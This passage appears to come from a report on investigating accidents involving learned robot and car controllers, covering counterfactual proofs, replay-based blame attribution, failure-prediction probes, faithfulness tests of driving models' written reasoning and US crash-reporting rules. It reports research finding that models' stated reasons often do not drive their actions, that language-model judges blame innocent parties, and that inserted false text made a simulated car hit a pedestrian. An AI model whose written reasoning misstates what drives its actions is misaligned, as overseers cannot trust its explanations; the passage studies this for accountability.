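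Most queries took under 20 seconds on a workstation. The position range raised the number of program paths from 3 to 19 and made queries take 20 to 30 times as long. A third car outside the junction added no paths but roughly doubled the time.

*soid* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024) adds a web page for lawyers and regulators who don't write code. The user moves a slider to the critical moment, changes the scene through menus, and then asks whether the car might or would have moved.

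The tool examines the whole program as it runs, which matters when the fault lies between components. In a second test, a health-risk program expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. Its learned decision tree was correct, but the program classified a high-risk person as low-risk. The researchers asked whether any other weight would have produced a high-risk result, and soid found one in about four seconds. If version 4.2 sent distances in metres to a monitor that expected centimetres, tests of either component alone could likewise miss the fault.

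### What the proofs assume, and what has scaled since

An investigator who uses soid needs the program itself, so in practice the maker must hand over its code. The logs must be accurate, and the software must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. The learned model must also be small.

The proofs also cover only the car's decisions. The tool has no model of the outside world, so it can prove that a car would have stayed still but not that this would have prevented a collision. Judson and colleagues chose this limit because a car's decisions reveal more about its design than an outcome that other drivers also affect. They do not claim that the pathological car has intentions. An investigator describes its behavior, and a court can then judge the company that released it.

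In their 2024 paper, Judson and colleagues left support for deep neural networks to future work and suggested building on solvers made for such networks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is difficult to test this way partly because of its size and partly because it receives images. The simulated car received the other car's position as a number, which an investigator can relax. In a VLA's images, moving the guest ten centimetres changes thousands of pixels, and there is no simple equation for which ones change or by how much.

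The kitchen robot's safety monitor is much better suited to this kind of test because it is conventional code. If it works from a list of people and distances, an investigator could check whether it would have stopped the arm at any distance up to 60 centimetres. The answer might establish the monitor's part in the accident without analysing the VLA.

Replay has worked on much larger systems than proof has. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) reran systems built from language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and reproduced their outputs exactly. They fixed the weights and random seeds and ran one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. Running several together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding and can change the output.

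Each replay covers only one situation, so no number of replays can prove that the arm would always have swung, though a single replay in which it stops is enough to show that it might have stopped. If the arm swings in all 300 replays of situations drawn at random from some set, the investigator can be 95 per cent confident that it swings in at least 99 per cent of that set. That may be enough for many purposes, but someone still has to justify the choice of set.

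### When the controller acts at random

If a VLA builds its movements from random numbers and nobody logged the seed, investigators have to compare how often the harm occurs with and without a factor. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the harm would not have happened without a factor, given that both the factor and the harm did occur:

PN = [P(harm | factor) − P(harm | no factor)] / P(harm | factor)

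Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives this formula from two assumptions and notes that writers on attribution rarely state them. The first, exogeneity, is that the other influences on the harm are unrelated to whether the factor is present. The second, monotonicity, is that the factor never prevents the harm.

Suppose the kitchen robot's seed is lost, and engineers simulate the accident 1,000 times with fresh seeds. Under version 4.2, the pan spills on the guest in 700 runs. Under version 4.1, it does so in 30. For the update:

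PN = (0.70 − 0.03) / 0.70 = 0.96

The engineers then go back to version 4.2 and remove the steam from the images. The guest is burned in 450 runs. For the steam:

PN = (0.70 − 0.45) / 0.70 = 0.36

The subtraction is justified by monotonicity, the assumption that steam never prevents a spill. Under this assumption, 450 of the 700 burns would have happened without the steam, and the other 250 needed it. The two results add up to more than 1 because a burn can require both the update and the steam.

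If the standard is "more likely than not", meaning above 0.5, the update meets it but the steam does not. Under this formula, a factor meets the standard whenever it more than doubles the rate of harm. Whether a court should treat such a rate as proof of what happened on one evening is a legal question.

Engineers can ensure exogeneity in a replay because they choose which version runs. Exogeneity is much harder to defend with data from customers' homes, where owners who install updates promptly may also cook most often. Monotonicity is doubtful even in a replay, because steam might make the network hesitate in some runs and so prevent a spill.

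Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, raise a more basic problem. The usual formula treats the result of each run as already determined by something hidden, such as the seed. If the mechanism is truly random and nothing is hidden, the alternative is a fresh draw, and PN is simply 1 − P(harm | no factor). They also study a weaker form of monotonicity, in which the factor never makes the harm less likely but may still prevent it by chance. The usual formula then gives only the lowest possible value. Their formulas give these results for the kitchen, assuming exogeneity throughout:

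| Further assumption | Update (0.70 and 0.03) | Steam (0.70 and 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| The factor never prevents a burn | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| The factor never makes a burn less likely | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| None | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.79 |
| Pure chance, with nothing hidden | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The finding about the update holds under every assumption, but the same data can put the figure for the steam above or below 0.5, depending on the assumptions. An expert who reports 0.36 without stating those assumptions leaves out the part of the analysis most open to dispute.

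The row that assumes pure chance probably fits a robot poorly, because the random seed is a hidden variable. That leaves only a range of estimates for the steam's effect, which doesn't settle the question. If the maker had logged the seed, a single simulated replay without steam could have answered it directly, provided the simulation was accurate.

Harm also varies in severity. Without the steam, the guest might have had a first-degree burn instead of a second-degree one, and a yes-or-no calculation doesn't capture that difference. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the calculation to outcomes with several ordered levels.

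### Designing a car so that causes are easier to find

Engineers can also use causal models before any accident. Kacianka and Pretschner modelled three ways to arrange control of the Uber test car, and asked who could be accountable under each if the car hit a pedestrian. In their simplified model, the car avoids the pedestrian if its trajectory (T) changes, and Uber's software (S), Volvo's emergency braking (E) and the safety driver (D) can each try to change it.

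If the driver can take over at any time, T = S ∨ E ∨ D. Suppose none of them acted and the car hit the pedestrian. Changing D from false to true prevents the crash, so the driver's failure to act was a cause. If the driver has no influence on the car, T = S ∨ E, and changing D makes no difference. The driver then cannot be accountable for the crash, regardless of where they were looking. In the remaining design, the driver's input passes through Uber's software. The engineers then have to specify which of the two prevails; otherwise, both remain possible causes.

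Kacianka and Pretschner find accountability clearest in the design that gives the driver no influence, because only Uber would be accountable for a crash. They add that a manufacturer may prefer one of the other designs because, with a human in the loop, the system can make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable. A regulator could spot this moral crumple zone in the design before the car reached a road.

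The maker can also use the model to justify not logging variables that have no causal influence on the outcomes that matter. Leaving them out saves storage and protects privacy, but it is risky if the model is incomplete. An engineer drawing a causal model of Rose's robot, for example, would probably not have included the cleaner's disinfectant.

The bigger weakness is that these models don't represent time, and every variable is either true or false. The Tempe operator started to steer, but far too late. In a model that recorded this as D = true, the car would have missed Herzberg. Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge that real models are rarely binary and that timing matters. A model of a physical machine should probably include how long each person needs to act, or it will assign responsibility to people who had no time to act.

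### Dividing responsibility among several machines

In a warehouse, one company's planner may instruct another company's vehicle, which hands a crate to a third company's robotic arm. Du and Chen designed Audita to work out how much each contributed to an accident. Every command includes its sender's signature, references to the earlier messages it acts on, and its intended effect. The system uses cryptographic hashes to make later changes to the messages detectable.

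After an accident, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It applies Halpern's modified definition to the rest and grades each cause:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

|X| is the number of factors in the cause, and |W| is the number of other variables held at their actual values. Two commands that were each enough to cause the harm form one cause with two factors, so each gets a grade of ½. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. Audita then replays the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

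Its report uses four questions from negligence law: whether a party had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how serious the harm was. A company can therefore learn that its robot broke a rule but did not contribute to the injury.

Du and Chen tested Audita on more than 1,000 simulated incidents with structures based on 42 public records of robot accidents. They measured error as the total difference between the reported grades and the correct ones. Audita's average error over five types of incident was 0.000. They also tried three ways of prompting a language model to judge the same incidents, and the best had an error of 0.303. The method of removing one command at a time had an error of 0.433.

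The language models did worst when nobody was at fault. In 300 such incidents, Audita blamed no one, while the language models named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 incidents, a worker was struck during maintenance because nobody had sent a command to halt the machine. Audita correctly identified the missing command. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless the prompt listed the party that had failed to send the command. An insurer that gives a chatbot a robot's log and asks who was responsible should expect it to name someone even when nobody was at fault.

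Audita's perfect score shows that the software calculates its definition correctly, but not that investigators or courts would agree with the results. The benchmark's correct answers come from rerunning the simulated incidents and applying the same kind of definition that Audita uses. On failures by teams of language models solving mathematics problems, the version of Audita that did not use the correct answers had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge. Shapley-value attribution, which divides credit among the participants, had an error of 0.223, but it beat Audita with the smallest model.

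Most of Audita's advantage seems to come from replay. On a benchmark of 184 logs that nobody can replay, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for language-model judges. A maker that keeps a detailed log but discards the old software would lose most of the benefit.

Several other limits would matter in a real dispute:

- **Duties.** When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the registered duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. If a manufacturer writes the duties, it has a large say in who is to blame.
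- **Unrecorded influence.** When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the recorded channel, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. Audita did not shift it to anyone else.
- **Computing time.** The time roughly doubles with each extra candidate cause. It was 0.92 seconds for 8 candidates and 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days.
- **Insiders.** A company with a valid signing key can arrange its own conduct so that an innocent party becomes a real cause of the harm. Du and Chen managed this in all 600 attempts. Audita never found the innocent party culpable, because it had breached no duty.

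In the kitchen, Audita could record the VLA's command to the arm and the monitor's failure to send a stop, and grade both. It works on messages between components, so it could not show what inside the VLA produced the command.

### Errors that the simulator adds

An engineer who wants to know what version 4.1 would have done in the kitchen can feed it the recorded images, but only until it moves the arm differently from how the arm moved in the accident. After that, the recorded wrist-camera images show the view from a place where the arm would no longer be. At 30 frames a second, each camera recorded 24 images in the 0.8 seconds between the guest's step and the spill. If the two versions diverge at the fourth image, the simulator has to generate the remaining 20 for each camera that moves with the arm or has it in view.

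The simulator also has to predict how hot oil moves in a tilting pan, and what the guest would have done if the arm had slowed down. The guest might have stepped back, or reached for the glass anyway. There is no recording to check these predictions against. Du and Chen avoided much of the difficulty by using a deterministic simulated facility. They say the next step is to use a simulator that models physical contact, and they have not yet tested Audita on physical robots.

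A small error in a simulated rate can change a conclusion. If the true rate of burns without steam were 0.35 instead of 0.45, the probability of necessity would rise from 0.36 to exactly 0.50. The same ten-point error would not change the conclusion about the update. If the rate under version 4.1 were 0.13 instead of 0.03, the probability would fall from 0.96 to 0.81, still well above the threshold.

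Engineers should therefore simulate the accident as it happened before they change anything. If the simulated arm does not swing left when the real one did, they have little reason to trust the simulator's results for other situations. Audita applies this check strictly and stops if a replay that should be exact differs from the record. A physical simulator will never match exactly, so its users need to state in advance how large a difference they will accept. A match on one evening can be luck, so the simulator should also reproduce the thirty earlier times the arm moved a pan without a spill.

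The engineers should then vary whatever they could not measure, such as the depth of the oil and the guest's reaction time, and report how often the outcome changes. If the simulated arm misses the guest by three centimetres but the simulator's positions are accurate only to within five, the engineers cannot conclude that the guest would have escaped the burn. The maker will usually own the only simulator of its robot, so the guest's expert needs access to the simulator's settings as well as its results.

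## Explaining a controller learned from data

If engineers replay the kitchen accident without the steam and the arm stops, they know that the steam mattered, but not what the vision-language-action model (VLA) did with the images it received. Researchers try to find out in four main ways. They colour the parts of an image that influenced the output, read the network's internal activity with a second program, ask another model to describe the failure from the logs, or read text that the VLA wrote before moving.

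### How a VLA produces a movement

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model with 2.9 billion learned weights. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. A vision encoder turns the camera image into lists of numbers.
2. A language model receives those numbers together with the instruction, and writes a short text that names the objects in view and the next motion.
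3. From the image, the instruction and this text, the same model outputs the next ten movements at once, each as seven numbers.
4. The arm carries them out, and the cycle starts again with a new image.

Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models, uses a separate stage to generate the car's path. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), a vision encoder of 27 processing blocks feeds a language decoder of 36 blocks, which writes the reasoning. A third network then refines random numbers into a path for the car. This network receives the image data as well as the text, so the images can affect the steering directly, not only through the written reasoning.

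The blocks all do similar arithmetic. In simplified form, each multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds some more learned numbers b, and applies a fixed function f:

y = f(Wx + b)

The same lines of code run whether the arm stops for a guest or swings towards one, and only the numbers differ. During training, software repeatedly adjusted the weights to bring the network's movements closer to recorded demonstrations. No engineer wrote a rule such as "stop if a person is within 60 centimetres", so nobody can point to the line that failed, whereas they could in the kitchen robot's safety monitor. Reading the weights does not help much either, because nearly all of them affect nearly every movement.

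### Heat maps over images

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. To make one, software takes the image, the network and one chosen output, such as the word "brake", and estimates how much each region contributed. Much of a heat map's appeal is that people can read it at a glance.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained small vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. For two of the models, they compared such heat maps with the objects that had caused real accidents. The overlap between map and object, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover, was about 8 to 11 per cent for the smaller model and 15 to 20 per cent for the larger one.

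A low overlap may mean that the model ignored the dangerous object, or that the map failed to show that the model used it. Oh and Lee therefore masked parts of the frames before the collision and counted how often the decision changed. People changed their decisions most often when the cause of the accident was masked. Most of the models showed no such pattern. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7 per cent of cases when either the cause or an irrelevant object was masked, and in 45.8 per cent when a patch of background was masked.

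The masking test is better evidence than the heat map because the researchers changed the image and observed the result. However, a masked image may look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the model's output.

Suppose a heat map of the kitchen robot's last image is brightest over the guest. The map would look the same whether the network detected the guest and steered badly or misclassified the guest's sleeve as part of the worktop. A map of what contributed to the swing also doesn't explain why the arm failed to stop, unless the software directly compares the outputs for swinging and stopping.

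### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal numbers. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VLA-TuG, which warns that a robot is about to fail and predicts how.

At each step, the VLA-TuG probe takes 6,144 numbers from one layer of the VLA, which are averages for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, converts them into a failure score and a probability for each of ten failure types, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. The probe raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. It is about 0.2 per cent of the VLA's size and adds roughly a tenth of a millisecond per step on a graphics processor.

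The researchers trained the probe only on the part of each failed episode before the failure. They reasoned that activity recorded after the robot drops a bowl would train the probe to recognize a dropped bowl, which is no use for a warning. They released a dataset of 3,180 labelled episodes with about 289,000 snapshots of internal activity, covering two VLAs in simulation and on a real robot.

They compared VLA-TuG with eight other detectors. Some measure how close the VLA's internal activity is to that of earlier failures, some look for inconsistent movements, and two versions of a detector called SAFE also learn from internal activity. The score below rises with the share of failures a detector catches before they happen, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40 per cent. Flagging episodes at random would score about 20.

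| Tasks the detector had not seen | VLA-TuG | Best of the other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO benchmark, π0.5 model | 47.9 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO benchmark, GR00T model | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, entirely new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 |

VLA-TuG has a clear advantage on new skills, but on the real robot every detector was close to chance for unseen tasks. The researchers set the alarm threshold to meet targets for both false alarms and missed failures. On familiar tasks, both targets were met in every run that their procedure certified. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40 to 86 per cent of the certified runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for two rival procedures. Their procedure left between 4 and 7 of the 14 runs uncertified, which is useful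 to know before relying on the alarm.

How much an alarm means depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the kitchen robot spills one pan in a hundred, and a probe catches 80 per cent of spills but also raises an alarm on 10 per cent of safe moves. The chance that an alarm is followed by a spill is:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.075

More than nine in ten alarms would be false, so an alarm in the robot's log just before the burn would be weak evidence that the network was already malfunctioning.

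The predictions of failure type are even rougher. On unseen simulated tasks, VLA-TuG's first guess was up to 79 per cent more accurate than always naming the most common type. Each type counted equally in the score, so if all ten types appeared in the test, always naming the most common would score 10 per cent and VLA-TuG at most about 18. On the real robot, its advantage on unseen tasks was 8 per cent.

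Even a perfect forecast that a grasp is about to fail would not explain why. The internal activity that the probe reads may accompany the failure without causing it. In one demonstration, the researchers paused a robot after an alarm, nudged it towards a mushroom and let the VLA continue. The grasp succeeded, so the alarm evidently came early enough to be useful. But to find out what caused the bad grasp, they would have had to change the internal activity itself while keeping the images fixed, and see whether the gripper moved differently.

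### Narrating a failure from the logs

Another approach is to give the robot's records to a separate model and ask what went wrong. Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song introduced an influential version in *REFLECT* (2023). Their software turned images, sounds and robot states into written summaries at several levels of detail. A language model checked the robot's subgoals in order and, when it found one the robot had missed, used the detailed record from that moment to explain why. If the robot had met every subgoal and still failed, the model looked for a mistake in the plan.

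In *AHA* (2024), Jiafei Duan and colleagues trained a vision-language model specifically to explain robot failures. To get failures with known causes, they altered successful simulated demonstrations so that they failed, for example by weakening the robot's grip or making it choose the wrong object. Their model outperformed the second-best model, GPT-4o, by about 10 per cent.

General-purpose models can now label videos cheaply. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to label their videos with a timeline and, for failed episodes, the time and type of failure. Labelling cost about one cent per failed episode. They treated these labels as correct when they trained and tested their probe, VLA-TuG, so any mistakes Gemini made carried over into it.

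A narrating model works only from the records. It may accurately describe how the gripper tilted the pan as the arm turned, which would help with a timeline, but a video doesn't record what the network computed. The model also tends to give a fluent answer whether or not the records support one, as Du and Chen found when they asked language models to assign blame.

Engineers can check a cause the model describes by acting on it. If the stated cause is a loose grip and the failures stop once engineers tighten it, the diagnosis was probably right. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on robots and other embodied agents that use language, and found that only 30 traced an observed outcome through to a changed decision or attempt. They classify *AHA*'s diagnoses as judgements, which don't correct anything until they affect what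 the robot does.

### Separating a wrong decision from a failed movement

Before examining a network, an investigator needs to know whether the error came from it. If a robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model commanded the arm to stay still and a faulty motor moved it, studying the model won't explain the movement.

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that separates choosing an action from generating the motion. A general-purpose vision-language model controls a human-like body that has to find an object, walk to it and, in about half of the episodes, sit on it. Every half-second, the model picks one small action and its size, such as turning by 30 degrees, and separate software generates the motion. The body can hit walls and knock things over, but it never loses its balance.

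In the researchers' tests, the robot walked 97 per cent of the commanded distance on average and turned 99 per cent of the commanded angle, but on stairs it achieved only 74 to 79 per cent of the commanded step. Most failures must therefore come from the model's choices rather than from how the robot carried them out.

The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1, completed the whole sequence in 16.8 per cent of the episodes that included sitting. Across all nine, a model found its target in 5,473 episodes but failed to reach it and stop in 68 per cent of them. The researchers classified these failures by applying fixed rules to the logs. In 34 per cent of the failures, the model did not detect that the body had arrived or was stuck. In another 30 per cent, it reported that it had arrived while still more than 20 centimetres away. In the 513 episodes where a model reached a seat but failed to sit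 on it, the most common mistake was lowering the body where there was nothing to sit on.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, found nearly the opposite on a real, inexpensive robot arm. They ran four learned controllers 20 times on each of four tasks and found that unstable execution was the main source of failure. The two findings are compatible, because a cheap arm has loose joints and imprecise motors, while the HumanCLAW simulation omits these problems. But Yu and Qiu had to give each failure a single label, and they counted repeating a motion without making progress as an execution failure, although a bad decision could also cause it.

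In the kitchen accident, the logged motor positions could show whether the motors were at fault, but not what the vision-language-action model (VLA) had decided. Some VLAs, however, do record their decisions.

### Reasoning text written before the movement

Alpamayo writes a sentence explaining its path before it produces the path, for example that it is nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. The sentence may not have influenced the path, so an investigator can't assume that it gives the real reason for the movement, even though it comes before the movement and so isn't a post hoc explanation in the usual sense. In OmniDrive, another driving model, the part that plans the path does not receive the reasoning text.

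*Do What You Say* (2025) introduced the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a match doesn't prove much about whether the model followed its plan, because it could compute its movement from the images alone and produce matching text alongside. They argue that in a faithful model, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn right, and the model must not be able to restore the original path from the images.

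A faithfulness test turns this idea into an experiment, in which researchers change the stated reason, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes:

1. Run the model and save its images, text, random seed and movement.
2. Put the same text back through the editing software, and confirm that the movement stays the same.
3. Replace the text with a paraphrase, and measure how far the movement shifts.
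4. Replace it with text that gives a different reason or decision, and measure again.
5. Subtract the paraphrase's effect from the effect of the changed meaning.

If D is the average distance between two paths, the result is:

Δ = D(changed text, original) − D(paraphrase, original)

The subtraction matters because a network may react to any change in wording. A result near zero means the stated reason had no more effect than its phrasing.

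### What the tests have found

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four driving models. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres. They tested AutoVLA and ORION on one set of driving scenes and the Alpamayo models on another.

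| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to removing the text than to changing its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning, but its largest shift was only a fifth of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. This small effect isn't necessarily a defect, because a car should give little weight to a sentence that contradicts what its cameras show, and blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison.

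More worryingly, when Alpamayo-1.5's original text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, even though the text had less influence on the path. The measure uses only the end of each path, so it may misjudge a car that moves around a truck and returns to its lane.

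Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the model had named as its reason, then had the model write new text. The new text consistently omitted the object, but the path did not always match the new text. In one example, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed roughly the same.

In *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Uber found a similar difference between models in a driving simulator. ORION's text agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, which would normally count in its favour, but the text affected ORION's driving regardless of what it meant. An inserted text that made ORION slow down had almost the same effect when the researchers shuffled its words into nonsense, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

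Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When the researchers kept inserting text about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. When they inserted a false statement that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had always stopped without that statement. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper bound because the tests used simulated images, whereas Alpamayo was trained on real footage. They also note that if the text influences how the car drives, it can explain an accident, but a mistake in it can also cause one.

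Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, instructions that named the wrong object, and then replaced its reasoning text with the text it would have written for the right instruction. The correct text raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, a little over half of the loss, but left it 38.0 points below normal. This is good evidence that the arm's movements depended on the text. However, the researchers chose simulated tasks in which only language determines the goal, and the effect would probably be smaller where the scene makes the task obvious.

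### Whether the stated reason is the right one

A model can act on its reasoning even when that reasoning has little to do with the scene. Oh and Lee trained some of their models to write a counterfactual before each decision, identifying what caused the accident and what would have happened without it. soid answers similar counterfactual queries by examining a program, but these models simply write the text.

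The training changed decisions, mostly towards caution. On videos of normal driving, versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with this training chose to stop or slow down in 61 to 69 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 25 per cent for versions without it. But the trained models were no better at changing their decisions only when the real cause disappeared. They had apparently learned to associate writing about accidents with braking. Oh and Lee tested fairly small, open models, so the result may not hold for specialised driving systems.

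*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which objects affect a car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across models, answer accuracy did not correlate with the accuracy of the predicted paths. If a manufacturer shows a court how well its model answers questions about traffic, the court therefore learns little about why the car moved as it did.

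Training a model to plan accurate paths does not reliably improve its written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, one with extra reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a reward for text that is consistent with the scene, the action and itself. On a set of rare, artificially altered scenes, this model responded to the changes 1.6 times as much as a leading model. They acknowledge, though, that consistent text can still be a rationalisation.

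A manufacturer can also check whether a car's reasoning matches its path while it drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a monitor that does this. If the monitor logged a mismatch, an investigator would have reason not to trust the car's explanation. If it logged none, the investigator would still have to run the faithfulness test.

Averages over many scenes don't show whether a robot's written reason affected its movement in a particular accident either. If the kitchen robot had written "moving left because the left side is clear", its maker could replay that moment with "a person is on the left" in its place. If the arm still swung left, the original sentence was not the reason for the swing. If the arm stopped, the sentence had affected the movement, and the engineers could investigate why the network wrote it with a guest standing there. The maker can run this test only if the text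 was saved along with the other data needed for a replay.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

After an accident, the manufacturer usually runs the post hoc explanation methods, and it may have to pay if they implicate its software. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argue that such explanations are unsuitable when the party providing them has a stake in the result. Different methods, and different settings of one method, often explain the same decision differently. There is no independent record of a complex model's true reasons, so nobody can prove which explanation is wrong. The manufacturer can therefore try several and present the one that suits it without fabricating anything, and the recipient cannot tell that it did so.

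The kitchen robot's maker could do this easily. It might generate heat maps from several layers of the network and show the guest's lawyer the one that is brightest over the steam. It could also ask a narrating model about the greasy lens and leave version 4.2 out of the prompt.

If the problem is that the maker chooses the explanation method, a regulator could fix the method and its settings before any accident, or an independent laboratory could run it. Either would leave the maker fewer choices, but the maker could still train its network to do well on a method it knew in advance. The laboratory would also need access to the network.

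Another reply is that an opponent can test the predictions of some explanations. If the maker claims that the steam caused the swing, the guest's expert can replay the accident without the steam.

The guest's expert would have to trust only the recordings and the archived software, not the maker's account. The result can still depend on which edit is tested. Alpamayo-R1's path moved 0.48 metres when Manalu and colleagues rewrote its decision, but only 0.07 metres when they substituted a decision from another scene. A party could report only the figure that supported its view of whether the text mattered, so both sides should see every edit that the maker tried.

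Bordt and colleagues' objection is also weaker inside the company. An engineer looking for a bug gains nothing from a heat map that makes the controller look good, and will discover that a heat map is misleading when the repair based on it fails.

A more radical approach is to build machines that need less explaining. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. She observed that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be the model itself. Readable models work well for decisions based on a table of facts about a person, but it is hard to see how a readable formula could turn camera pixels into a steady grip on a pan.

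A modular design is a more realistic compromise. Guo and colleagues describe systems in which a language model writes a program that calls separate perception and control routines, so engineers can inspect the step between language and movement. Learned controllers combine language and movement more tightly, which makes it harder to examine what language contributed. Even in a modular system, an investigator has to confirm that the later parts used the earlier parts' output.

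Modularity may reduce performance, because the planner doesn't receive anything the perception program leaves off its list. But separate checks can improve it. In HumanCLAW, a verifier reviews each proposed action and can replace it, for example if the body is about to walk into an obstacle. When Siyao and colleagues removed the verifier in a test of 100 episodes, the share in which the model reached its target and stopped fell from 27 per cent to 2 per cent.

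The kitchen robot has a readable module for stopping the arm, its safety monitor, but none for choosing the arm's direction. Its maker could add a program that approves each sweep of a hot pan before the arm begins, and could log each approval with the information it was based on. An investigator could then find out why the robot allowed a swing towards the guest, even if nobody could fully explain why the VLA proposed it.

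## What regulators require companies to report and explain

Regulators rarely examine a learned controller directly. They usually start with what the company is required to report and use that to decide whether to ask for more. The first report is therefore important, but the company writes it within days of the accident, often before its engineers know why the machine moved as it did.

### The American crash reporting order

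For road vehicles in the United States, the main rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Bosch and NVIDIA. These companies must report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. With Level 2 assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises.

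| System in use | What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ADS or Level 2 | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days |
| ADS only | A vehicle needed towing | Five days |
| ADS only | Property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |

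The five-day period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not checked the facts. According to NHTSA (2026), a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

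Companies must update a five-day report if they receive materially new information, but they don't have to look for it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. They also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so these data alone aren't enough to calculate crash rates. A company whose Level 2 cars transmit little data may never learn of a crash, and may therefore look safer than a competitor that collects more data.

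The order does not apply to the kitchen robot, which is not a motor vehicle. It also does not cover a car that nearly hits someone, unless the car contributes to another vehicle's collision.

### What a published crash report leaves out

Most of the form covers the circumstances of the crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a filing by the robotaxi developer Avride, lists clear weather, a street, a collision with a passenger car, no airbag deployment, and a person in the vehicle. It also gives the software version, RC-03-27, and states that the car was within the conditions it was designed for. Companies can explain why a crash happened only in a free-text narrative.

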